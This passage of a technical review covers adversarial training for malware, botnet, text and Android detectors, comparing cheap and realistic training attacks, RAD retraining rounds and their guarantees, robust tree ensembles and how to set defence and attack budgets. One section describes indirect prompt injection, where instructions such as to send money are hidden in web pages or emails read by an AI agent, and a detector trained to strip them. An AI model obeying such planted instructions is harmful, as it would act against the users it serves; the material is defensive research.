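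The AIMED result has its own weakness, because there was no second realistic attack equivalent to PWWS. AIMED changed 266 features in every example it produced. The forest may have learned to recognise that pattern, which would stop AIMED but not a different program that edits malware.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested whether using more adversarial examples could make up for their lower quality. They extended the DeepWordBug fine-tuning from 5 epochs to 20, which produced about four times as many adversarial texts, and raised the number of low-compute malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. Robust accuracy on the texts fluctuated but never reached the level that fine-tuning with TextFooler had achieved in 5 epochs. On malware it stayed flat. They conclude that if low-compute examples bring no improvement on a small scale, no amount of computation will help. A fourfold increase in two domains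 cannot prove this, but it is a sensible default when deciding how to allocate computing time.

### Why PGD worked on botnets

Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation is that cheap examples help when they resemble realistic ones in three respects. One is the direction of the change, which they measure by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Another is what they call aggressiveness:

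aggressiveness = distance from the original to the altered input / distance from the original to the nearest genuine example of the target class

The target class is the one the attacker wants, such as benign software, and the nearest example must be one the classifier labels correctly. The last respect is which features the attack changes.

Setting the first two measures beside the results gives a mixed picture:

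| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, cheap attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Protection from the cheap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | full |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | full |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | none |

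The malware row fits the explanation, but the others don't fit it well. Film reviews and the Neris botnet have nearly the same cosine similarity, and the unrealistic attack matches the realistic one's aggressiveness far better on film reviews. Yet training on the unrealistic attack gave full protection on Neris and not on film reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe PGD and FENCE as similarly aggressive because their values, 0.12 and 0.49, differ by only 0.37, but FENCE moved its inputs about four times as far.

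To explain the text results, they add that TextFooler's examples are more spread out. For positive film reviews, their measure of spread was 71.7% higher for TextFooler than for DeepWordBug. For the botnets, they point to a single feature, the total bytes sent from port 443, which both attacks changed more than any other. These explanations are plausible, but the authors found them after seeing the results, and each domain has a different one. Nobody varied one property while holding the others fixed.

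The malware measurements also have problems. The published table gives aggressiveness a standard deviation of zero for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. A few thousand non-negative numbers with that mean cannot have such a large standard deviation, so the two entries were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files dominate AIMED's mean of 42.26, which does not represent a typical file well. The cosine similarities are odd too. PGD and MoEvA2 have the same mean similarity to AIMED, 0.39, with the same spread, even though PGD changed almost every feature and MoEvA2 changed only those describing byte frequencies.

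A simpler explanation for the malware result is the budget. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave PGD and MoEvA2 an L2 budget of 0.1, while AIMED made much larger changes. AIMED mostly changed features that record which system functions a program imports, and many of these are yes-or-no entries. If the features run from 0 to 1, flipping one entry is a change of size 1, ten times the budget, so MoEvA2 could not have made it however long it ran. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that MoEvA2 kept to byte frequencies because the constraints on them are easier to satisfy, but the version without constraints did the same. Rerunning MoEvA2 with a larger budget would show how much of its failure came from a lack of realism and how much from the small size of its changes.

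It seems safe to conclude that a low-compute attack used for training must at least be able to change the same features as the realistic attack, by comparable amounts. A defender can check this on a few dozen examples before training.

### Realistic changes without real files

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) introduces AutoRobust, a middle course between perturbing features freely and building every file. It hardens a malware detector that reads a sandbox report listing the files a program opened, the registry keys it wrote and the system functions it looked up. AutoRobust edits the report directly, but only in ways that an edited program could reproduce. It may add entries to any category and replace entries in any category except the system functions. It may not remove entries, because that could require rewriting the program. If it renames a file, it changes the name everywhere in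 the report.

Running every altered program for the required 150 seconds would have made one full training session last about seven years, while editing the reports instead took 45 hours on average. The researchers also modified the sandbox's monitoring software to confirm that a running program could produce such edits. Edited reports are enough for a defender, who needs only the features that a working file would have, whereas an attacker has to build the file itself.

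The paper argues that defenders should train on all the feasible changes and only those. The malware experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues supports training on all the feasible changes. Their botnet experiment counts against excluding infeasible ones, since training on PGD's infeasible examples protected the networks completely against FENCE.

### Training on varied attacks

Even a realistic attack may find only a few of the ways to evade a classifier. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) warned that adversarial training works best against the attacks used in training, and suggested drawing examples from more than one attack. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) have since compared a narrow training attack with a varied one on seven Android malware detectors.

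Both attacks insert "gadgets", self-contained pieces of code taken from benign apps. They draw on the same gadgets and differ only in how they choose among them. APG chooses greedily, based on how much each gadget contributes to lowering the detector's malware score. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In the version used for hardening, the reward is the drop in the detector's score after each insertion, so both attacks have full access to the detector.

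McFadden and colleagues hardened each detector in 15 rounds. In every round, they trained a new REPLICANT policy against the current detector, kept every distinct evading app that turned up along the way, and retrained the detector with those apps added. The collection includes the clumsy successes of a half-trained policy as well as the efficient ones of a finished policy. New examples dried up after about five rounds, so they doubled the training given to the policy every five rounds. They then did the same with APG, which has no training phase and supplied the examples it found while attacking each app. The average success rates against the hardened detectors were:

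| Attack in the test | Detectors trained on APG | Detectors trained on REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG | 35.6% | 16.3% |
| REPLICANT | 62.4% | 9.9% |

Training on REPLICANT protected better against APG than training on APG did. Part of this advantage comes from one detector, a linear model that APG still evaded every time after 15 rounds of training on APG. Without that detector, APG's success rates (top row) become 24.9% after training on APG and 17.4% after training on REPLICANT, and REPLICANT's (bottom row) become 56.2% and 10.0%. The advantage therefore shrinks against APG but hardly changes against REPLICANT. The advantage also varies by detector. For a random forest, REPLICANT's success rate was 77.4% after training on APG and 1.9% after training on REPLICANT. For a neural network called DeepDrebin, the figures were 12.1% and 7.2%.

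McFadden and colleagues credit the diversity of the examples. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of quantity, because keeping every success found during training probably yields many more examples per app than a greedy search does. A comparison with equal numbers of examples, like the one Dyrmishi and colleagues made, would help settle this.

The unseen attacker in this test also had the same gadgets as the defender. In another experiment, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using only half of the gadgets. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it was restricted to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when it had them all. For detectors trained on APG, the rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Training on varied combinations of known edits gave almost no protection against new edits. A defender with limited time should therefore probably add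 to the list of possible edits before improving the search over them.

At first, the retrained detectors were worse on average at ordinary detection. McFadden and colleagues measured this by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In the first month after training, the average score was 80.4 for the original detectors, 77.3 after training on APG and 74.8 after training on REPLICANT. One linear detector fell from 78.7 to 60.8. Over three years, as the apps changed, the retrained detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, though all of them did badly.

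Routine updates can also undo the hardening. A fixed REPLICANT policy had an average success rate of 0.1% over the three years when McFadden and colleagues left the hardened detectors alone, but 19.4% when they updated the detectors each month with newly labelled apps. Adding fresh adversarial examples to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. A new policy trained against the updated detectors would be a harder test.

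### Paraphrases and altered embeddings

With text detectors, too, a crude attack did about as well as a more realistic one. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents a detector for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions, such as to send money, in a web page or email that an AI agent will read while working for a user. The detector classifies each sentence, and the software deletes the malicious ones before the agent sees the text.

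The detector turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. Half of them describe the sentence alone, and the other half describe how it changes the embedding of the user's request and the surrounding text. An attacker can rewrite the sentence but cannot set these numbers directly. Liu and colleagues call feature-space attacks "only very crude proxies" for rewording, so they tried two kinds of training example. One kind alters the embedding itself with a single gradient step, limited to a quarter of the average feature size, and they recomputed it for every batch. For the other, they asked a language model to paraphrase each malicious instruction, with three versions in each of seven styles. They generated these once, without testing them against the detector. In both cases they fine-tuned the detector on a weighted loss:

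loss = α · (loss on adversarial examples) + (1 − α) · (loss on original examples)

The test used a stronger attack. Another language model rewrote each injection over six iterations, using feedback from the defended agent. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, the results were:

| α | Tasks completed, altered embeddings | Attack success, altered embeddings | Tasks completed, paraphrases | Attack success, paraphrases |
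|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

"Tasks completed" is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes when there is no attack. "Attack success" means the agent did what the attacker wanted, which is stricter than getting past the detector.

Liu and colleagues found that the two methods give nearly the same trade-off between usefulness and security, with paraphrases usually preserving slightly more usefulness. The lowest attack success rates are misleading, because a detector that deletes most of the text stops the attack but also keeps the agent from doing its work. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, training on paraphrases with α = 0.1 left the agent unable to complete any task. Small differences are also hard to interpret. With α at only 0.001,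 completed tasks on AgentDyn fell from 36.7% to about 27%. That is a large drop for so small a weight, and it may partly reflect variation between training runs.

This is weaker evidence for training on low-compute attacks than it seems. The paraphrases are real text, but nobody optimised them to evade the detector, so the experiment compares two approximations of the test attack and has no equivalent of training on AIMED. Liu and colleagues left the stronger attack out of training so that the detector would not learn only that attack's patterns.

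### Running a pilot

PGD protected botnet detectors and did nothing for a malware detector, and no measurement yet predicts reliably which will happen on a new dataset. A small experiment can find out directly:

1. Choose the most realistic attack available and set aside test inputs that no training attack will touch. If possible, choose a second realistic attack for testing only.
2. Run each candidate attack on the same training inputs and keep the same number of successful examples from each. The candidates should include the realistic attack, and perhaps a shortened version of it.
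3. Retrain one copy of the classifier on each set, and one on the original data alone. Keep every other setting the same, and repeat with different random seeds.
4. Run the realistic attack afresh against every copy. Record robust accuracy, and accuracy on unaltered inputs.
5. For each cheap attack, calculate the share of the realistic attack's benefit that it recovers:

share recovered = (R_cheap − R_none) / (R_realistic − R_none)

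Each R is the robust accuracy of one copy of the classifier, and the subscript gives the attack it trained on. For the tweets, tested against TextFooler, training on DeepWordBug recovered (19.2 − 11.56) / (43.21 − 11.56), or 24%, of the benefit of training on TextFooler. Training on PGD recovered 3% of the realistic attack's benefit on malware and 100% on the Neris botnet. The ratio means little if training on the realistic attack brought little benefit, because the denominator is then close to zero.

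The pilot can be small when the expected differences are large. With 200 test files and a robust accuracy near 76%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect AIMED's gain of 19 points. At AIMED's speed, generating 300 training examples would take about four hours, and testing four copies of the classifier on 200 files each would take about ten hours.

If an attack that takes little compute recovers nearly all the benefit, the defender can use it for the full training set. If it recovers little, it is reasonable to double the number of examples once as a check, but the flat results at four times the number suggest going no further. The time is better spent generating realistic examples or applying feasible edits directly to the features, as AutoRobust does.

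Another run worth doing is to remove some of the permitted edits from the training attack, retrain the classifier, and then let the test attack use all of them. If the attack's success rate jumps as it did for the Android detectors, the classifier has learned to resist only particular edits, and the defender will have to retrain it whenever attackers find a new edit.

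## Running the retraining in one pass, in rounds or in every batch

After the pilot, the defender knows which attack to train on and has to decide how often to run it. One run against the finished classifier may be enough. Otherwise the defender can alternate attacks and retraining until the attack finds no new evasions, or attack the current model in every training batch. Each extra run takes computing time, but it may catch weaknesses that retraining introduced.

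### A single pass

Simonetto and colleagues used this procedure for both neural networks and random forests:

1. Train the classifier on the original data.
2. Select the malicious training inputs that it labels correctly. An attacker has no reason to alter the others.
3. Attack each of these inputs within the defence budget.
4. Keep only outputs that satisfy the constraints and get the wrong label. If an input yields several, keep the one that the classifier mislabels most confidently.
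5. Label these examples malicious, add them to the original training data and train the classifier again.

Mislabelling adversarial examples in step 5 can make the classifier much easier to evade. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added adversarial malware labelled as benign to a training set. These files made up only 0.5% of the data, but the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. A defender could make this mistake by collecting suspicious files from live traffic and letting the current classifier label them, because it labels evading files as benign.

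Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write that adding adversarial examples and retraining once gives no significant robustness. This is too sweeping, since one round of retraining on AIMED's examples protected a random forest well against AIMED. The claim is more plausible for an attacker who adapts to the retrained classifier. If the first attack evades detection by removing suspicious calls, the retrained classifier may rely less on calls and more on some other feature, which the attacker can then change.

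The early Android experiment by Grosse and colleagues is a poor test of a single pass, because the extra epoch was a single batch. That batch would have held only about 333 apps, since 100 adversarial apps made up 30% of it, so the small and erratic effects are unsurprising. Grosse and colleagues recommended repeating the procedure against each new version of the network.

### Retraining in rounds

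Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned the repetition into an algorithm called RAD, for "retraining with adversarial examples". It works as follows:

1. Give each malicious training input x its own set, N(x), to hold the altered versions of x.
2. Train the classifier on the original data and everything in these sets.
3. Attack every malicious input x against this classifier. If the attack finds no evasion worth its cost, it returns x unchanged.
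4. Add the result to N(x) if it is not already there, and note that something new has turned up.
5. If anything was new in this round, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and output the classifier.

On the detector with one feature and a budget of 2, RAD runs like this:

| Round | Malicious training inputs | Threshold | Result of the attack | New example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 | 6 drops to 4 and evades; 7 and 8 cannot | 4 |
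| 2 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 3.5 | no file evades | none |

RAD therefore stops after the second round with a threshold of 3.5 if each N(x) contains x from the start. In the published version, the sets start empty, so an input that the attack returns unchanged counts as new the first time. For the one-feature detector, this adds a third round in which nothing changes.

When every feature has a finite number of values, RAD must eventually stop, because each round that continues adds at least one new example from a finite set. It took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments by Li and colleagues. With continuous features, an attack that starts from random points may return slightly different feature values each time, so the defender needs a tolerance for treating two examples as the same. Li and colleagues also mention stopping after a fixed number of rounds, or once the classifier's parameters hardly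 change.

RAD stops when the attack finds no new evasions, but the attack may keep finding old ones that the classifier has trained on and still gets wrong. A defender should therefore check the attack's success rate in the last round as well as the number of new examples.

### Why the training loss is an upper bound

RAD comes with a guarantee, which compares two totals. The first is the adversarial risk A(θ), the loss of a classifier with parameters θ when the attacker alters every malicious training input:

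A(θ) = Σ over benign x of l(θ, x) + Σ over malicious x of l(θ, a(θ, x)) + r(θ)

Here l is the loss on one input, a(θ, x) is the attack's output for x against this classifier, and r(θ) is a term that discourages extreme parameters. The second total is the training loss J(θ) on the data RAD has accumulated by the last round:

J(θ) = Σ over benign x of l(θ, x) + Σ over malicious x of [Σ over x′ in N(x) of l(θ, x′)] + r(θ)

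Let θ* be the parameters of the classifier that RAD outputs. The proof takes four steps:

1. RAD has stopped, so the attack found nothing new against θ*. For every malicious x, the output a(θ*, x) is already in N(x).
2. J(θ*) therefore includes the loss on every one of these outputs.
3. J(θ*) may include other terms as well, from earlier rounds, but no loss is negative. Leaving these terms out cannot raise the total, and what remains is A(θ*). So J(θ*) ≥ A(θ*).
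4. A(θ*) cannot be smaller than the lowest adversarial risk that any parameters achieve. So J(θ*) is at least as large as this optimum too.

Li and colleagues state the result for the optimum in step 4. Step 3 is more useful in practice because it concerns the classifier the defender will deploy. If that classifier's final training loss is small, the attack does little damage on the training inputs. A large training loss is harder to interpret because J may contain many altered versions of each input, while A contains only one.

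The one-feature detector shows that the training loss can be lower than the adversarial risk before RAD stops. Suppose the loss is the number of mistakes and there is no r(θ). In the first round, the training loss is 0 but the adversarial risk is 1, because the attacker can reduce the file with 6 calls to 4 calls, and that version is not yet in the training data. In the second round, both are 0.

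The guarantee covers a real attacker only if the attack used in RAD is at least as good as theirs. Suppose the defender's attack can remove just one call. It can reduce the six-call file only to five calls, which is still above the threshold of 4.5, so it finds no evasion. RAD then stops in the first round with a training loss of 0, which looks like success, even though an attacker who removes two calls still evades the classifier.

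The defender must also not remove or reweight examples after adding them. If the defender removes an altered input that the final attack returns, step 2 of the proof fails. Removal can also make RAD cycle, with each retraining reopening an evasion that an earlier one had closed. Giving the adversarial examples a weight w below 1 is less harmful, because the same argument still shows that A(θ*) is at most J(θ*)/w, but a weight of 0.05 makes the bound 20 times looser. The added examples increase the proportion of malicious data, and adding more benign inputs is a safer way to restore the balance. It leaves the guarantee intact because extra terms can only increase J.

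Even when all these conditions are met, the guarantee applies only to the training inputs. Testing whether it carries over to malware the classifier has never seen requires a new attack on test data.

### Correcting for an attack that misses the optimum

Finding the best evasion exactly is often too hard. Li and colleagues use a simple search called coordinate greedy, which picks one feature at random, changes it to lower the sum of the classifier's score and a penalty for the changes, and repeats until the sum barely falls. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so they run it from L random starting points and keep the best result.

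Let p_L be the probability that this search still misses the optimum, and B the number of malicious training inputs. On average, the attack misses the optimum for B·p_L of them. Li and colleagues add this number and a margin for bad luck to the bound. With probability at least 1 − p, the lowest achievable number of mistakes under the best attack, plus r(θ), is at most J(θ) + δ, where

δ = B·p_L + (√(ln² p − 8·B·p_L·ln p) − ln p) / 2

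The loss in J must count each mistake as at least 1. With 1,000 malicious inputs and 95% confidence (p = 0.05), δ is about 19 mistakes if the search misses the optimum 1% of the time and about 126 if it misses 10% of the time. The correction is therefore small when the search is good, but it becomes nearly useless as misses grow more common.

In their tests, p_L fell quickly towards zero as they added starting points. On a new problem, though, the defender can only estimate p_L, because measuring it exactly would require knowing the optimum. The correction also covers only random search failures. It does not cover edits the defender never gave to the attack, and those edits defeated the hardened Android detectors.

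Coordinate greedy changes one feature at a time, which breaks the loan equation at the first step. To work on constrained data, the search would have to change linked features together, as FENCE does.

RAD can use any attack, including one that imitates people. In an earlier experiment, volunteers edited ten spam and phishing emails to get them past a filter, and researchers trained a model to imitate their edits. Li and colleagues used this model as the attack in RAD, then tested the retrained filter on the volunteers' real edits and found it clearly more robust than the original. The volunteers were much less effective than the automated attacks, so a defender who trains against an optimal attack may be preparing for a stronger opponent than the real one.

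### What each procedure costs

The procedures differ in how often they train the classifier and how often they attack each malicious input:

| Procedure | Full trainings | Attacks per malicious input | Suitable classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 2 | 1 | any |
| RAD with R rounds | R | R | any |
| Fine-tuning | 1, plus a few epochs | 1, or 1 per adversarial epoch | mainly neural networks |
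| Adversarial training for E epochs | 1 | E | mainly neural networks |

With a slow attack, the second-to-last column determines how long retraining takes. AIMED takes about 19 hours to attack 1,500 malware files once, so RAD would need roughly 4 days of attacks for 5 rounds and 16 days for 20. Attacking each file in each of 50 epochs would take 39 days. AIMED's target in that experiment was also a forest, which does not train in batches. With PGD, even 50 epochs of attacks take two and a half minutes.

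Adversarial training is therefore practical mainly with fast gradient attacks. An attack with K gradient steps adds K passes through the network to the one that ordinary training needs, so training takes about K + 1 times as long. The estimate of 8 to 10 times as long would correspond to 7 to 9 steps. PGD's examples may be infeasible in a constrained domain, so a defender who chooses adversarial training there needs either a fast attack that respects the constraints or a pilot showing that PGD's examples help.

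Li and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the computation RAD needs. The first is to group similar malicious inputs into clusters and attack only the centre of each. This cut the running time on the spam data while accuracy stayed fairly stable. In a constrained domain the centre may be infeasible, since the average of several loans will generally break the instalment equation. It would be better to attack the real input nearest the centre. The guarantee then covers only the inputs that RAD attacked. The second is for models that learn by small gradient steps. The defender adds one new adversarial example at a time and updates the model on it instead of retraining from the beginning, which brings RAD close to adversarial training.

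Adversarial training generates examples in every batch by attacking the model being trained. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also generated examples in every batch, but by attacking a different model. It hardened a private version of Magika, Google's tool for recognising file types. At each training step, the attack replaced bytes in clean files to raise the loss of the public Magika model, and the researchers added the altered files to the batch with their correct labels. The private model became resistant to changes of about five bytes, but examples with more altered bytes still transferred to it from the public model. Because the attack used only the public model, it could not find weaknesses that the private model developed during training. In this respect the procedure is closer to retraining in a single pass, although the computation it requires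 is closer to that of adversarial training.

### Effects on ordinary accuracy

Li and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers trained with and without RAD recognised unmodified handwritten digits. RAD never significantly reduced accuracy for logistic regression, a linear support vector machine or a neural network, and in some cases it improved accuracy. They suggest that the added examples help the classifier generalise.

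The Android detectors did not all come through so well. In the results of McFadden and colleagues, three of the seven account for more than nine tenths of the drop in the average first-month F1 score after retraining on REPLICANT:

| Detector | F1 before | F1 after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| SecSVM (linear) | 78.7 | 60.8 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 76.8 | 65.9 |
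| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| HCC (neural network) | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 79.4 | 80.1 |

A linear model gives each feature a single weight, so it cannot learn that a piece of benign code is suspicious only in combination with something else. This probably explains the two linear detectors' losses, but not DRMD's. Linear models did fine on the digits, perhaps because those classes are much easier to separate.

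In the Magika experiment, accuracy on clean files fell from 99% to 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it could change 15. *RoMA* (2025), which introduces a form of adversarial training for tracing malware to its source, reports that its own model had the highest accuracy on clean files, but that two ordinary networks were more accurate than the other adversarially trained models. None of these experiments compares a single pass, rounds and adversarial training on the same data, so they cannot show which lowers clean accuracy least. The type of classifier and the size of the training attack seem to matter at least as much as the schedule.

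### Tree ensembles

A decision tree compares features with thresholds, checking for example whether a file makes more than 4.5 suspicious calls, so its output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. There is no gradient to follow, but *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) uses the thresholds to list every attack that needs checking. Suppose a forest splits on the number of calls at 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and an attacker can reduce a file's calls from 6 to as few as 4. The search has to try only one value in each interval the attacker can reach, such as 4, 5 and 6. With several mutable features the combinations multiply, so the method is slow, but it finds the worst attack the attacker's rules allow instead of an approximation. It is therefore suitable for RAD when the ensemble is small enough.

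Boosted trees also allow something similar to adversarial training. A boosting algorithm adds one tree at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. In adversarial boosting, before adding each tree, the defender crafts several altered versions of each training input and adds to the training data the version that the current ensemble is most likely to misclassify.

Calzavara and colleagues object that adding adversarial examples to the training data minimises the average error over the original data and a sample of attacks, which may not protect against the worst attack. This is consistent with RAD's guarantee, which holds only when the attack is optimal and has found no new adversarial examples against the final classifier. Adversarial boosting does not include this final check.

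Their alternative, TREANT, accounts for the attacker while building each tree. For every possible split, it separates the training inputs into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker can send either way. It then scores the split as if the attacker sends the last group to whichever side gives the larger loss. In the one-feature detector, splits at 3.5 and 4.5 both separate the original files perfectly, so an ordinary tree-building algorithm scores them equally. With a budget of 2, the attacker can move the six-call file to the benign side of 4.5 but cannot move any malicious file below 3.5. TREANT therefore chooses 3.5, without generating any adversarial examples.

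Each further split can give the attacker a new option. In a small example by Calzavara and colleagues, the loss under attack was 3.7 after the first split. A second split that looked helpful raised it to 3.75, because the attacker could now do more damage by leaving one input unchanged. TREANT prevents this by constraining later splits, and in the example the loss fell to 3. On three datasets, it beat earlier methods for robust trees by roughly 10% to 20% in ROC AUC against the strongest attacker. TREANT requires a new learning algorithm, whereas RAD can use the defender's existing tree software.

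### Solving the game exactly

For small problems, the defender can calculate the best classifier instead of approaching it in rounds. Li and Vorobeychik treat the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first chooses a classifier and the attacker, having seen it, chooses the best alteration of each malicious input. Their method, SMA, is for linear classifiers with yes-or-no features. It writes the whole game as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Listing every possible attacker response would make the program enormous, so SMA starts with a few and adds others as needed.

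On spam data with 30 yes-or-no features, RAD's F1 score was nearly as high as SMA's, and RAD was much faster. SMA can handle only about 10 to 30 features, while Li and colleagues ran RAD on 2,000. SMA is still useful as a check because it is exact. A defender can cut a problem down to its most important features, solve it with both methods and see how much worse RAD performs.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, extend the game to text represented by lists of continuous numbers. When the attacker has several equally good responses, they assume it chooses the one that hurts the defender most. Earlier versions of this approach let the attacker change the data without limit, which could produce nonsense. In their example of a phishing email, replacing the text with random letters evaded the classifier more convincingly than rewording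 it did, but no reader would fall for it. They therefore require the altered text to stay similar to the original. The reworded email had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original and the random letters 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 would allow the rewording and exclude the random letters.

This made the classifier better on average than the unrestricted version. But the attacker in the model changes the list of numbers rather than the words, so a list can pass the similarity test without matching any email that someone could write.

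### How many adversarial examples to add

Recent papers use different ratios of adversarial to clean data. The Magika experiment appears to add one altered file for each clean file it attacks. McFadden and colleagues add every distinct evading app they find in every round. Benfield and colleagues count each clean and each adversarial example once in the loss, so the ratio depends on how many inputs the defender gives the attacker to alter. Liu and colleagues, in their work on prompt injection, set the balance with the weight α in the loss.

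RAD can greatly increase the proportion of malicious inputs in the training data. Suppose there are 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs, and each malicious input yields a new example in each of ten rounds. The proportion of malicious inputs rises from 9% to 52%. A classifier trained on the larger set may label more inputs malicious simply because malicious inputs have become more common. Some of its apparent robustness would then come from this tendency, which also causes more false alarms.

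A defender can reasonably start with one adversarial example per attacked malicious input in each round, as in RAD. After each round, the defender can measure the false alarm rate on benign validation data and the success rate of a fresh attack. If false alarms rise too far, the defender can first try adding genuine benign inputs, and then raising the threshold for the malicious label. Either change may let some evasions through again, so the defender has to rerun the attack afterwards.

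## Setting the defence budget against the attack budget

Every attack in a retraining schedule needs a perturbation budget, ε, which the defender has to choose before knowing how much real attackers will change their inputs. Once the classifier is in use, attackers can study it and make any change that is possible and worth the effort, including changes larger than ε.

The defence budget is a training setting, like the number of rounds, and the defender can choose the value that produces the best classifier. The attack budget is an estimate of what attackers can do, so it must come from knowledge of the domain. The formula for adversarial training uses one set of allowed changes for both, which is a reasonable starting point. But a large defence budget tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and a small one sometimes protects against much larger changes, so the best defence budget may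 be well below the attack budget.

### Success curves for the one-feature detector

The one-feature malware detector shows how the two budgets interact. Its three malicious files make 6, 7 and 8 suspicious calls, and its threshold is 4.5 before retraining and 3.5 after retraining with a budget of 2. The number of files that evade it depends on how many calls the attacker can remove:

| Calls the attacker can remove | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
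|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files evading, threshold 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Files evading, threshold 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Retraining has moved the whole curve by one unit, so the attacker has to remove one more call to reach the same success rate. The apparent benefit depends on the attack budget used in the test. With a budget of 3, the success rate falls from two in three to one in three, but with a budget of 5, it stays at 100%.

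Retraining with a budget of 1 changes nothing, because the attack finds no evading file to add.

With a defence budget of 3, the six-call file can drop to 3 calls, the same as one of the benign files, so no threshold labels both correctly. If the defender lowers the threshold to 2.5 to catch the altered file, one of the three benign files becomes a false alarm. With a defence budget of 4, the threshold has to fall to 1.5, and two of the three benign files become false alarms. Each of these increases in the defence budget moves the attacker's curve by one more unit and turns another third of the benign files into false alarms. Real classifiers can show the same pattern, as the hardened Magika model did when the training attack could change more bytes.

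### The fourfold protocol

Simonetto and colleagues gave the attacker in their tests four times the budget they had used in training. They measured both as L2 distances, with each feature scaled to between 0 and 1. On that scale, the largest possible distance is the square root of the number of features, which gives a rough way to compare the datasets:

| Dataset | Defence budget | Attack budget | Largest possible distance | Attack budget as a share of it |
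|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.05 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 2.9% |
| Botnet traffic | 1.0 | 4.0 | 27.5 | 14.5% |
| Malware | 0.05 | 0.2 | 155.6 | 0.13% |
| Phishing addresses | 0.05 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 2.5% |

The botnet attacker's share is more than 100 times the malware attacker's, because Simonetto and colleagues used the same budgets for malware as for loans, even though the malware data has 24,222 features. The ratio is four in every case, but the attacks differ greatly in scale.

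The budgets for the loans can be expressed in money. The example here is the $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month, again assuming that loan amounts in the data span $40,000 and instalments $1,500. An applicant who changes only the amount, and lets the equation set the instalment, can cut the loan by about $1,500 within the defence budget and about $6,000 within the attack budget.

A fourfold L2 budget can also give the attacker much more than four times the room. L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of features changed, so four times the budget pays for 16 times as many changes of the same size. If the attacker shifts each feature by 0.02, the defence budget covers six features and the attack budget covers all 28 mutable ones. (This ignores the equations between features, which would restrict both.)

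Simonetto and colleagues describe the factor of four as an established standard and cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), but that paper contains no factor of four and recommends no ratio between the two budgets. It recommends attacking a defence within the limits the defence claims to handle. If a defender claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to stay within 1.5 to count as breaking the claim. Carlini and colleagues still consider larger attacks useful research, since such attacks can reveal that a defence has limited practical value.

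Whether the fourfold protocol follows this advice depends on what the defence budget means. If training at 0.05 amounts to a claim of robustness up to 0.05, an attack at 0.2 tests robustness beyond that claim. If the claim is about attackers with a budget of 0.2, and 0.05 is only a training setting, the protocol is legitimate. But the defender then needs a reason to train at 0.05 instead of 0.1 or 0.2, and Simonetto and colleagues don't give one.

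The paper explains its choice of attack budget. In a sweep of ε from 0.025 to 0.4 on the undefended loan network, C-PGD stopped improving at 0.1 and MoEvA2 at about 0.2. The paper uses 0.2 so that both attacks are near full strength when the defences are measured. That is a sound way to get a demanding test, but it doesn't establish that applicants can make changes of this size. The paper never varies the defence budget, so the attack success rates it reports after retraining, from 0.8% on the botnet network to 85.2% on the loan network, each apply to a single pair of attack and defence budgets.

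A fixed ratio can also hide an improvement. Under the fourfold protocol, a one-feature detector retrained with a budget of 2 would face an attacker who can remove 8 calls. All three files would evade it before and after retraining, even though each would need one more removal to evade the retrained detector.

### Small training budgets for decision trees

Calzavara and colleagues ran the experiment most directly relevant to the defence budget. They trained tree ensembles at several budgets and then attacked all of them at the largest, using data on incomes, wine quality and credit card defaults. Each change to a feature uses up part of the total budget. The smallest training budget was a quarter of the attack budget for incomes and a sixth for the other two datasets, so the gaps were at least as wide as in the fourfold protocol.

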